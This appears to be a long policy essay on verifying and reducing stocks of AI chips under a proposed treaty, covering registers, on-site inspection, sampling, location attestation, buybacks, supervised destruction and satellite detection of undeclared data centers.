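Registering every card would take about 200 million entries, and owners would have to update the register whenever they sold a card or moved house. If each entry cost $20 to create and check, the total would be $4 billion, or about $400 per H100e, compared with $20 to register an H100.

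Even very good compliance would leave too many cards uncounted. If 95 percent of owners registered, 10 million cards would be missing, or about 500,000 H100e in the middle case. The inspectorate couldn't tell whether somebody had gathered 38,000 RTX 5090s or millions of people just hadn't registered. As with past firearm buybacks, many owners would have no receipt and wouldn't want to deal with the government.

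The privacy objection is at least as serious. A register would list where people keep expensive equipment, which would be useful to thieves. Inspectors would have to enter homes to check it, or every PC would need software that reported its hardware and location to an authority. Governments could later use that software to watch people for other reasons. Almost all the people monitored would be gamers, artists or students with one or two cards.

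**Count bulk purchases and farms.** An inspectorate could instead leave individual owners alone and focus on anyone who brings many cards together. Retailers and wholesalers would report large orders, and farm owners would declare their farms once they passed the covered-cluster line (41 RTX 5090s, under MIRI's memory limit). The best argument for this option is that it spares ordinary individuals, an aim that also shaped MIRI's line. One gaming card can't train a dangerous model, and gathering enough cards to do so leaves a record of orders, leases and electricity bills.

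The rule would sometimes cover people it isn't aimed at. An internet café with 107 RTX 5070s would exceed the memory limit, and so might a film studio that uses gaming cards to render special effects. Such owners could file a short declaration and accept an occasional visit. A determined buyer could also split purchases among many shops and names, as cryptocurrency miners did when retailers limited each customer to one card. But the buyer would still have to keep the cards somewhere, and each additional person involved in the purchases might report them.

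Networks of scattered cards need a separate rule, because a project can use thousands of cards without owning or housing any of them. Whoever coordinates the work should have to declare it, including companies that rent out other people's idle cards. The coordinator would report the network's total computing power and what it was training, and contributors wouldn't have to register.

The case for exempting single owners would weaken if somebody trained a large model mainly on gaming cards in ordinary homes. An inspectorate could decide in advance how large such a training run must be to trigger a review of the exemption, and do its own tests of what current methods can achieve.

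## Checking declared chips on site

Anyone who holds a covered cluster would have to declare it, whether it is a hall of new accelerators or a film studio's gaming cards. The owner's declaration could be false, so inspectors need to confirm that the declared chips exist and stay at the declared location.

### The procedure

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has rules for some of the steps below. Ordinary auditing practice can supply the rest.

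1. Whoever controls a building declares the chips in it, and each owner separately lists its chips by site. The draft's register asks for location, type, quantity, the links between chips and, where available, serial numbers.
2. The inspectorate compares these lists with the records of chipmakers and server makers. If only the seller lists a serial number, somebody has to explain where the chip went. If only the owner lists it, the chip may be second-hand or smuggled, or a clerk may have mistyped the number. If two sites declare the same number, at least one entry is wrong.
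3. Inspectors make a first visit once the owner can no longer change the list. They count the servers and check that the building's power and cooling suit the declared number.
4. They identify each unit. Servers can report the serial numbers stored in their chips, so software can read thousands at a time. Inspectors then open a random selection of servers to compare the readings with the hardware.
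5. They seal the servers. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a case, but it shows afterwards that somebody did. Chips without a usable serial number get a tag that breaks when removed.
6. They come back at random times, with little or no notice, and test a new sample.
7. The owner reports every change. The draft requires 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval before any chip moves, and inspectors may watch the transfer. Failed chips stay on the list until the inspectorate certifies their destruction. The country updates its register at least every 90 days.

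Sealing the servers would be a large job. A single site with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would need 12,500 seals, one per server. For comparison, Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA figure of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide.

The rule on moves also covers repairs. If 5 percent of those 100,000 chips failed each year, about 14 would break every day, and the owner would always be holding about 190 dead chips whose notice period had not ended. That seems tolerable for an owner with spares, and the wait gives inspectors time to confirm that the chips are dead.

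Inspectors should pick serial numbers from the register and look for those chips on site to see whether any are missing. They should also pick chips on site and look for them in the register, because the first check can't find chips that nobody listed. They should visit an owner's neighboring sites on the same day, because otherwise the owner could truck the same servers from one to the next.

### Whether 120 days is enough

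The draft gives each country 120 days after the treaty takes effect to locate its covered clusters, list them and gather them in declared facilities. Large data centers can stay where they are and keep their current owners. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The deadline looks realistic for the large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that at most 1,325 data centers draw more than 10 megawatts. If a team of inspectors needs three days per site, including travel, it can visit 40 sites in 120 days, so 34 teams could visit them all. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which would take 250 to 750 teams to visit. By comparison, the IAEA monitors a little over 700 nuclear facilities. Inspectors could skip many of the small data centers at first, since most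 probably hold only ordinary computers, but any of them would have room for 17 H100s.

Moving the small clusters would take longer than listing them. If 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 200,000 H100e, is outside large data centers, rehousing all of it would take at least 200 megawatts of spare capacity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might require new buildings. In the meantime, owners could switch the chips off and put them in sealed warehouses, which need little power. A university that lost its only AI servers for a year could reasonably object, and some owners would presumably go to court.

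The draft also sets the same deadline for the register as for the consolidation. A country could therefore spend four months moving chips before it gave the inspectorate a complete list. The 14-day notices would document only the moves that owners admitted to. It would be safer to require the list within the first month and forbid most moves until then.

Scher and colleagues suggest a staged alternative. Sites with more than 100,000 H100e would have 10 days to comply, sites with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller sites would follow. They worry that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips. The risk seems acceptable if every owner has to file a list at the start and only the visits and moves happen in stages.

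### How many chips to test

Inspectors don't have to test every chip to find out whether many are missing. If *m* of *N* declared chips are missing or fake, and inspectors test *n* of them at random, then approximately

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − m ÷ N)ⁿ*

Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. Each test has a 99 percent chance of picking a chip that is present, so the chance of picking 298 present chips in a row is 0.99²⁹⁸, or 5 percent. Testing about 300 therefore gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The table gives the sample needed for other amounts, assuming inspectors don't test the same chip twice.

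| Missing or fake chips out of 100,000 | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 298 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 80 | 3,670 |
| 10 | 25,900 |

A developer could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year with 8,000 H100s, or one of 10^24 FLOP with 80. The goal quantity therefore determines whether an inspection takes a morning or becomes a major operation.

The same arithmetic works for the whole world. If owners declared 20 million chips and 8,000 were missing, about 7,500 tests would give a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one of the missing chips. This holds only if every declared chip has the same chance of selection. Suppose inspectors save on travel by visiting only 100 of 1,000 sites, chosen at random. If a cheat has taken all 8,000 chips from one site, the inspectors have only a 10 percent chance of visiting it, however many chips they test elsewhere.

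If 1,000 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would come up clean only one time in 20. This doesn't mean that after a clean sample there is a 95 percent chance that nothing is missing. The calculation assumes that the test detects every fake. If it detected only half of them, inspectors would need about 600 tests to have the same chance of finding one.

### Making a chip prove what it is

A label is much easier to fake than a working chip, so a cheat could fool inspectors who only count boxes or read labels. Prosecutors say Super Micro's compliance team was fooled this way.

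An inspector can give a chip a large random problem that needs most of its memory and that a weaker chip couldn't finish in time. A correct answer in time shows that a chip of about the right power is present, but not which one. To be identified, the chip needs a private key, a secret number built into its hardware. GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes how a chip uses its key to sign a challenge. The inspector sends an unpredictable message, the chip returns it with a signature that can't be produced without the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public record for that chip.

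| Trick | Reading labels | Timed problem | Signed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty case with a copied label | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Older chip in a newer chip's case | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Different chip of the same model | Misses it if the label is a copy | Misses it | Catches it |
| Real chip answering from another site | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

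To catch the trick in the last row, inspectors can disconnect the server from outside networks during the test. They can also time the reply.

Software can request a signature from every chip in a building at once, so inspectors would need sampling mainly for physical checks and for older chips that can't sign. They would still need to confirm that each signature came from a chip in the building.

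### Location attestation

Location attestation combines a signature with a stopwatch. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. So

*greatest possible distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds*

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Hainan, China's southernmost province, because that is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Replies to servers in other places narrow the area further.

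An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the cause may be a congested network. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. An inspectorate would need a rule that inspectors visit any chip that hasn't replied for more than a few days.

IAPS considers such schemes the most promising way to verify the location of chips after sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports IAPS estimates that they would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year in total. Those servers would be enough to tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or China, but not whether somebody had moved it from its declared data center to a warehouse across town. An inspectorate could narrow the location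 by putting its own server inside each data center, where a reply in a tenth of a millisecond would place the chip within 15 km, but even that area could contain a hidden site.

Some chips already sold could get this ability through an update to their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks the update wouldn't take Nvidia much work, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. If owners refused to install it, inspectors could visit them more often.

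It is less clear whether this would work on older chips. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, Nvidia's monitoring service covers its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it offers cryptographic attestation only for the newer two. By Jensen Huang's sales figures, this leaves out four million H100s and H200s. The limit may lie in Nvidia's service rather than the chips, since Transformer describes a demonstration of location verification on H100s. The service doesn't cover the older A100 and V100. For chips like these, inspectors would have to rely on seals and visits, or on a second processor installed beside the chip, as described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

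Scher and Thiergart identify keeping the chip's private key secret as the main security problem. Someone who extracts the key can put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia and take the chip to China. The computer will answer every challenge promptly and with a valid signature. GeoComply, which sells location technology, calls the key "unextractable", but Tee and Happel argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract it.

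How much this matters depends on how much work it takes to extract each chip's key. If each key takes weeks of laboratory work, a smuggler who wants to move 8,000 chips will probably give up, though a government might not. If a flaw in the firmware lets anyone read the keys, the whole system fails at once. This helps explain why estimates of when the technology could be ready differ so much. IAPS thought location checks against smuggling might take as little as six months. Scher and colleagues expect two to five years of development before on-chip controls could withstand a capable state trying to avoid getting caught, and another one to two years to retrofit old chips.

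Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a key. Their method recognized GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. It would have to be nearly as accurate on a full fleet, because an error rate of 0.1 percent among 100,000 chips would produce 100 false alarms each time they were all checked. If it worked at that scale, it might also help with older chips that can't sign a reply.

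### Nvidia's software and American rules

TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (December 2025) described an optional Nvidia software update that estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with the company's servers. Nvidia now offers a service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a program on the customer's machines sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud.

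On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, or about 1.4 percent of the seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Huang said Nvidia had sold outside China through October 2025. The requirement is aimed at the kind of company most often accused of diversion, but an inspectorate would need to receive the data directly, since both Nvidia and its customers have an interest in showing that no chips were diverted.

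Congress has been considering a broader requirement since May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the mandates were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that it considers at least some form of tracking practical.

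Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be location verification or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that periodic visits need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is right, and the Commerce Department could address it by requiring short-notice visits in its rules.

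The bill's scope is a bigger limitation for an inventory of existing chips. It would apply to a chip already abroad only if someone resold or moved it, and not to chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. An earlier draft also excluded consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Still, the bill would create some of the equipment and habits that an inspectorate needs.

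The bill's prospects improved in early December 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach three of them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The leaders had not released the final text by December 4.

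In November the Commerce Department, acting on its own, began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at a server reseller feared that this would delay honest customers in Malaysia, but said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. An inspectorate could similarly approve chip moves faster for owners who accept more monitoring.

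### Secrets, military sites and downtime

Companies would worry that inspectors might steal trade secrets. Counting chips exposes fewer secrets than checking what the chips compute, because inspectors need only serial numbers and test results, not code, data or models. To check use, Scher and Thiergart discuss having inspectors re-run part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak it, an approach they trace partly to work by Baker and colleagues. They call building such a data center "a tall order", but an inspectorate could start counting chips before one was built.

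The register itself is sensitive because it would show competitors how many chips a company has and how it connects them, and would give a hostile military a list of targets. Scher and colleagues even count it as an advantage that chips gathered in declared places are easier to disable. Governments have accepted a similar risk before. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and diagrams of their nuclear weapons sites in a classified agreement. A chip register could also be classified, with only national totals made public.

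Military sites are harder to check. Location attestation requires no visit and reveals only a chip's rough location, but a military computer with no outside connection can't answer challenges from a server abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points out that the bill's on-site audits would cover such computers. But the inspectors would be American, and China would be very unlikely to admit them to a weapons laboratory on the same terms.

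The draft by Scher and colleagues allows sensitive sites to replace some of foreign inspectors' access with automated checks. As a precedent, they describe the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories. The inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them, but couldn't enter the factories. Inspectors at the gate of a military data center could count chips going in and out in much the same way.

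Inspectors would still need to know how many chips were inside at the start. To check this, they could pick serial numbers from the site's declaration and have the host bring those chips to a separate room within an hour or two. They could test the chips there without seeing the rest of the building. This would verify the declared chips but would not detect undeclared ones, which a state could keep elsewhere in the building.

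Downtime is the easiest objection to answer. Suppose inspectors pick 300 chips at random from 100,000 and take each one's eight-chip server out of use for an hour. The owner loses about 2,400 chip-hours, or 0.1 percent of a day's output. The loss would be larger if all the chips were working on one training run, because removing a server can interrupt the whole run. To reduce that loss, inspectors could seal the chosen servers and wait for the run's next save point before opening them.

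Owners would object more strongly to some of the tamper-proofing. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure with a secure processor inside that monitors an AI chip, and the enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But if 0.1 percent of the enclosures on 100,000 chips gave a false alarm each year, they would destroy 100 good chips, worth about $3 million at H100 prices. Owners would more readily accept a seal that only records tampering, but an inspector would have to check it soon afterwards.

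## Buying back, surrendering and destroying chips

Once inspectors have found a chip, a regime can let it keep running under monitoring, move it, switch it off and seal it, buy it or destroy it. Most proposals would keep the hardware in use. Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips in declared facilities without changing who owns them. *Introducing Plan A* would similarly move nearly all chips to licensed data centers that auditors from the United States and China can visit. According to Astral Codex Ten, owners would need government permission to resell chips, and each country would eventually be able to halt any chip's work.

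Leaving chips in place is the cheapest option, but a country that quits the agreement has them installed and running on the day it leaves. Moving them to fewer sites makes them easier to watch but doesn't solve this problem.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch chips off whenever inspectors can't tell permitted work from forbidden work. Inspectors can easily check that the chips are off. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking, so chips stacked on a table are plainly not running. Storing the racks in another city would lengthen the time a country needs to restart. But the owner would earn nothing from the chips while they aged.

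Destruction is the only option that a departing country can't reverse. But it doesn't remove hidden chips, and it makes them a larger share of what remains. If 200,000 of 20 million H100e are hidden, they make up 1 percent of the stock, and destroying half of the declared chips would raise that to about 2 percent. A sanctioned project that has to stay ahead of any secret rival would be better off keeping its chips.

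The draft treaty also forbids countries from destroying chips without oversight, because a country that says it shredded 10,000 accelerators may have hidden them instead.

### What a buyback would cost

Buying chips makes the most sense for small clusters, which are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues rate compensation as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e and of little or no use for the largest ones. Governments could buy the chips outright, or owners could keep their chips but house them in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidized electricity.

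Used accelerators have no official price. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* warns that its price data do not come from independently observed sales, and most other published figures are asking prices. Barkr, which values loan collateral, puts a used H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 and an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 in *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* found A100 listings from $7,800 to $18,900, and used eight-chip H100 servers at $150,000 to $180,000, or as little as $18,750 per chip. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives a median asking price of $30,750 for a refurbished H100.

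Blackwell chips reached the resale market in volume only in early 2026, so the table uses IntuitionLabs' estimated price for a new B200, $30,000 to $50,000.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Low price | Middle price | High price | Middle price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | $7,800 | $12,500 | $18,900 | $39,000 |
| H100 | 1 | $18,750 | $27,500 | $30,750 | $27,500 |
| B200 | 2.5 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $16,000 |

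Suppose a scheme tried to buy the 1 percent of the world's AI computing power that is outside large data centers, or about 200,000 H100e. If A100s made up 10 percent of that computing power, H100s 60 percent and B200s 30 percent, the scheme would have to buy 62,500 A100s, 120,000 H100s and 24,000 B200s. They would cost $5.0 billion at the middle prices, with a range of $3.5 billion to $6.1 billion. Philpot estimates that the largest cloud companies spend more than $300 billion a year on GPUs, so they spend $5 billion in about six days.

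At the same average price, buying all 20.2 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 would have cost about $510 billion, and the stock has grown much larger since. A buyback is therefore affordable for small owners' chips but not for the whole stock.

### Setting the price

A flat buyback price per H100e would be too low for A100s and too high for B200s. At $27,500 per H100e, the owner of an A100 would get $8,800, well below its middle resale price, and would probably sell it elsewhere. The owner of a B200 would get $68,750, more than a new one costs. Dealers could buy new B200s and sell them to the government at a profit, and the scheme would pay for new production without removing any old chips.

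Separate prices for each model would reduce this problem. The scheme could also accept only chips whose serial numbers show they were made before a cut-off date. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its governing council cap annual chip production, which would stop sellers from replacing everything they handed in.

If the price is too low, owners of good chips will keep them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. At the higher rate, a chip brings in about $20,600 a year before electricity and other costs, so an offer of $18,750 would be less than one year's rent. A price that seemed generous in October could have been too low by March. But if the buyback price rose often, owners would wait for the next increase.

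If the price is too high, the scheme will attract junk. Philpot mentions an eBay listing for a used board with eight A100s at about $14,500, or roughly $1,800 per chip. If the government paid $12,500 for any A100, someone could buy that board, hand it in and make $85,500. Some broken chips are still worth buying, because a workshop might repair them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

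### Who would sell first

An owner will sell when the offer exceeds what the chip is worth to them, so the first chips sold will tend to be the least useful. The table shows a hypothetical stock of 10,000 undeclared chips.

| Chips | Number | Working H100e | Value to the owner, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken chips | 1,500 | 0 | $2,000 |
| A100s in storerooms | 3,500 | 1,120 | $10,000 |
| H100s in daily use | 4,000 | 4,000 | $27,500 |
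| H100s in a secret cluster | 1,000 | 1,000 | More than any likely offer |

An offer of $12,500 for any chip would bring in half of the chips but only 18 percent of the working computing power. Raising the offer to $30,000 would bring in 90 percent of the chips and 84 percent of the working computing power. This would cost $270 million, including $45 million for broken chips. If the government knew what each chip was worth to its owner and paid exactly that, the same 9,000 chips would cost $148 million.

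None of these offers would recover the secret cluster, which could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so the number of chips surrendered is a poor measure of the remaining danger. But a buyback does help the search if inspectors match each surrendered chip to the sales records, because that leaves fewer chips unaccounted for.

The government can avoid this selection effect by choosing the chips itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates "random return requests", which require an owner to send back particular chips at short notice, as highly effective. An inspectorate could turn these requests into compulsory purchases. Buying 300 randomly chosen H100s from an owner who declared 100,000 would cost about $8 million. If the owner had secretly sold 1,000 of them, the 300 would very probably include at least one that the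 owner could not deliver.

### Four earlier schemes

Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles, along with semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. Over about a year, its governments bought back some 640,000 guns for roughly A$300 million, funded by a temporary tax increase. Several states had never registered ordinary rifles and shotguns, so nobody knew how many banned guns there were. If the country had around three million guns in all, as estimates suggested, the buyback collected about a fifth of them. Most of the guns collected were .22-caliber rifles and shotguns, not military-style weapons. Australians later bought other, legal guns, and within about twenty years the country had roughly as many guns as before.

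New Zealand held a similar buyback in 2019 after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. It paid 95 percent of a model's listed price for a gun that was nearly new, 70 percent for one with normal wear and 25 percent for one in poor condition. A chip buyback could copy this by testing each chip before setting its price. Owners handed in or permanently modified about 61,000 newly banned guns. But estimates of how many of these guns existed ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so compliance could have been anywhere from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent.

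New Zealand had stopped registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 1983, but it kept individual records of the most restricted military-style weapons, so police could contact owners of those weapons who hadn't come forward. Serial numbers and sales records could let a chip inspectorate do the same for many accelerators, but not for most gaming cards.

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, which Russia would first dilute into reactor fuel. Deliveries ran from 1995 to 2013 and earned Russia about $17 billion. American monitors visited the Russian plants and measured the uranium during blending, but they didn't watch Russia take the warheads apart. The agreement specified a number of tonnes rather than a share of Russia's stock, so it didn't depend on the stock's original size, which outsiders still don't know.

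The deal gave Russia little reason to make new weapons uranium for sale. Its income depended on the price of reactor fuel, which is cheaper to make directly than by enriching uranium to weapons grade and then diluting it. A chip buyback could borrow this idea by paying in computing time at a declared data center. If the amount depended on how the surrendered chip performed in a test, nobody would profit from handing in junk. Owners who wanted computing power would lose little by trading in their chips, but the offer wouldn't interest those who wanted cash or secrecy.

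The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for destruction under inspection. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors monitored the destruction plants while they operated. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues note that members also declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

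The starting total came from countries' own declarations, and some were incomplete. Even perfect supervision of destruction can't show that a country declared everything. After Libya's government fell in 2011, the new authorities found mustard-gas shells that the old government had never declared. By early 2016, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared, but international investigators concluded that Syrian forces used sarin in 2017.

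### Proving that a chip is gone

Baker warns that a country could falsely claim to have melted its chips, and suggests having inspectors and unattended cameras at the destruction site. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires approved methods and a certificate for each destruction but leaves the details to an annex. A workable procedure could have five steps.

1. **Identify the chip.** Inspectors read the serial number stored in the chip as well as the one on the label, and look it up in the register.
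2. **Confirm that it works.** The chip solves a timed problem and, if it can, signs a reply.
3. **Destroy the processor and the memory.** Inspectors watch the machine from the moment the chip passes its test. An accelerator's memory stacks are only about a centimeter across, so a coarse shredder could leave some intact. Grinding the package into pieces a few millimeters wide would avoid this.
4. **Record it.** The certificate gives the serial number, date, method and witnesses, and only then does the register stop counting the chip as working.
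5. **Control the scrap.** Inspectors weigh what enters the machine and what leaves it. The owner can sell cases and power supplies, but the processor and its memory go to a supervised recycler.

The testing step matters because people could otherwise hand in fake chips to be shredded. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials, look for tampered stickers and test whether the equipment works.

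The memory has to be destroyed too because it may be scarcer than the processor. Each H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight. Ten thousand scrapped H100s would contain enough stacks for 6,250 Ascends, if a workshop could remove the stacks intact and Huawei could make them fit. That would be difficult, but Chinese workshops already move gaming cards' processors to new boards, which is also difficult. The draft's restrictions on salvaged parts therefore seem justified.

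Broken chips are harder to verify because they can't pass the test. A cheat could buy 1,000 dead H100s, give them the labels of 1,000 working ones, have the dead chips destroyed and keep the working ones. Opening the packages would confirm that they contain real H100 processors, but not which ones. Inspectors could look for owners with unusually high failure rates. Philpot cites a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 148 GPU failures in 54 days, a rate of about 6 percent a year. If an owner reported 30 percent, inspectors would want to see the repair logs. Another reason to pay something for dead chips is that buying them up would leave fewer for this trick.

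An owner who says chips burned in a fire or were scrapped should have to meet the same standard of proof. Otherwise, violators could hide chips by claiming they had been destroyed. The draft already treats broken chips this way, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for verified decommissioning of any chip declared inoperable or obsolete, to stop people from secretly reselling it. If the remains are missing, the chip should stay on the list as unaccounted for, even if the owner is probably honest.

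Resale prices are a good reason to doubt claims that chips were scrapped, since few owners would throw away a working A100 that could sell for $7,800 or more. Philpot describes specialist firms that buy, test and resell large companies' old servers, so a chip "sent for disposal" may well be running in someone else's server. Inspectors could trace many such chips by asking these firms for their purchase and sales records.

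The resale market is also growing. *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), from SiliconANGLE, reports that a marketplace for these used chips opened in July. Barnett warns that spreading chips among many small owners would make them much harder to consolidate later. Barnett would limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power through the cloud instead. Governments could do this before any treaty, and it would leave fewer chips to buy back.

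### Compensation, amnesty and rewards

Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, for which the Constitution requires just compensation. A rule that lets owners keep their chips and use them remotely might cost the government less than taking the chips, though owners could still sue over moving costs and lost income.

Governments don't always have to compensate owners when they ban something. In 2019 the US government ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, to destroy or surrender them without compensation. A federal appeals court rejected owners' claims for payment because a law against machine guns already limited their property rights. The Supreme Court later struck down the ban for other reasons. AI chips have no comparable history of prohibition, so their owners would have a stronger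 case for compensation.

The person who hands in a chip may not be entitled to all of the money. Barkr notes that the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 against its H100s. If a government bought chips that served as collateral, it would also have to deal with the lender. Lenders could help the inspectorate too, since they keep their own lists of the hardware that secures their loans.

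Smuggled chips are the hardest to price. Paying full price would reward smuggling, but if the payment were zero, holders would come forward only out of fear of getting caught. A reasonable compromise would be to offer amnesty from prosecution and a small payment until a fixed deadline. Honest owners who missed the declaration deadline could get the normal price during the same period. The offer would probably bring in dealers and small companies, but not secret government projects.

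Rewards for informants may work better against large hidden clusters, because somebody has to install and cool the machines. The draft provides for whistleblower protection and incentives. A reward of 10 percent of the chips' value would be $2.75 million for 1,000 H100s but only $220,000 for 80, even though 80 are enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year. A high minimum reward would therefore make sense. The rules should exclude anyone who hid chips to collect the reward for reporting them, but a technician who followed orders should qualify.

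### Whether to destroy working chips

The main objection to destruction is that most accelerators do useful civilian work. Destroying 200,000 H100e would waste roughly $5 billion of hardware at resale prices, and customers would lose the use of it. The objection seems right when inspectors can monitor a chip adequately in a declared data center. It is weaker when they can't, or when a government seems likely to leave the agreement and take its chips back.

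Baker's alternative is to require that chips be stored for a period before they are destroyed, so that any diverted on the way would be obsolete or unusable. Storage would also give governments time to change their minds, and the chips would lose most of their value before being destroyed. Until then, guards and inspectors would have to protect a warehouse full of working accelerators. If a country is likely to leave the agreement within a few years, destroying its chips at once would be safer.

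## Searching for undeclared chips

Declarations, inspections and buybacks cover only the chips that somebody admits to having. Inspectors have to find the rest from evidence such as rooftop cooling equipment, large electricity bills, purchase orders or tips from technicians. Sales records would show roughly how many chips have no known owner, but not where they are.

### Cooling equipment seen from above

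Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a large cluster needs outdoor machinery to get rid of it. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what an observer overhead would see for clusters of three sizes if the owner didn't try to hide the site.

| Size of site (H100e) | Power | Visible cooling | How it compares with ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building this small |
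| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-meter container, with no distinctive sign |

The largest site, with 10,000 H100s, stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of this size are mostly detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If owners try to hide their sites, clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

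Ten thousand H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. Satellites therefore detect sites reliably only at about the size where a site becomes a concern under a treaty with that limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 80 H100s for a year, which is fewer than the smallest site in the table has.

The main evidence for the 10 MW figure is a test of Joshua Clymer's classifier, which tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

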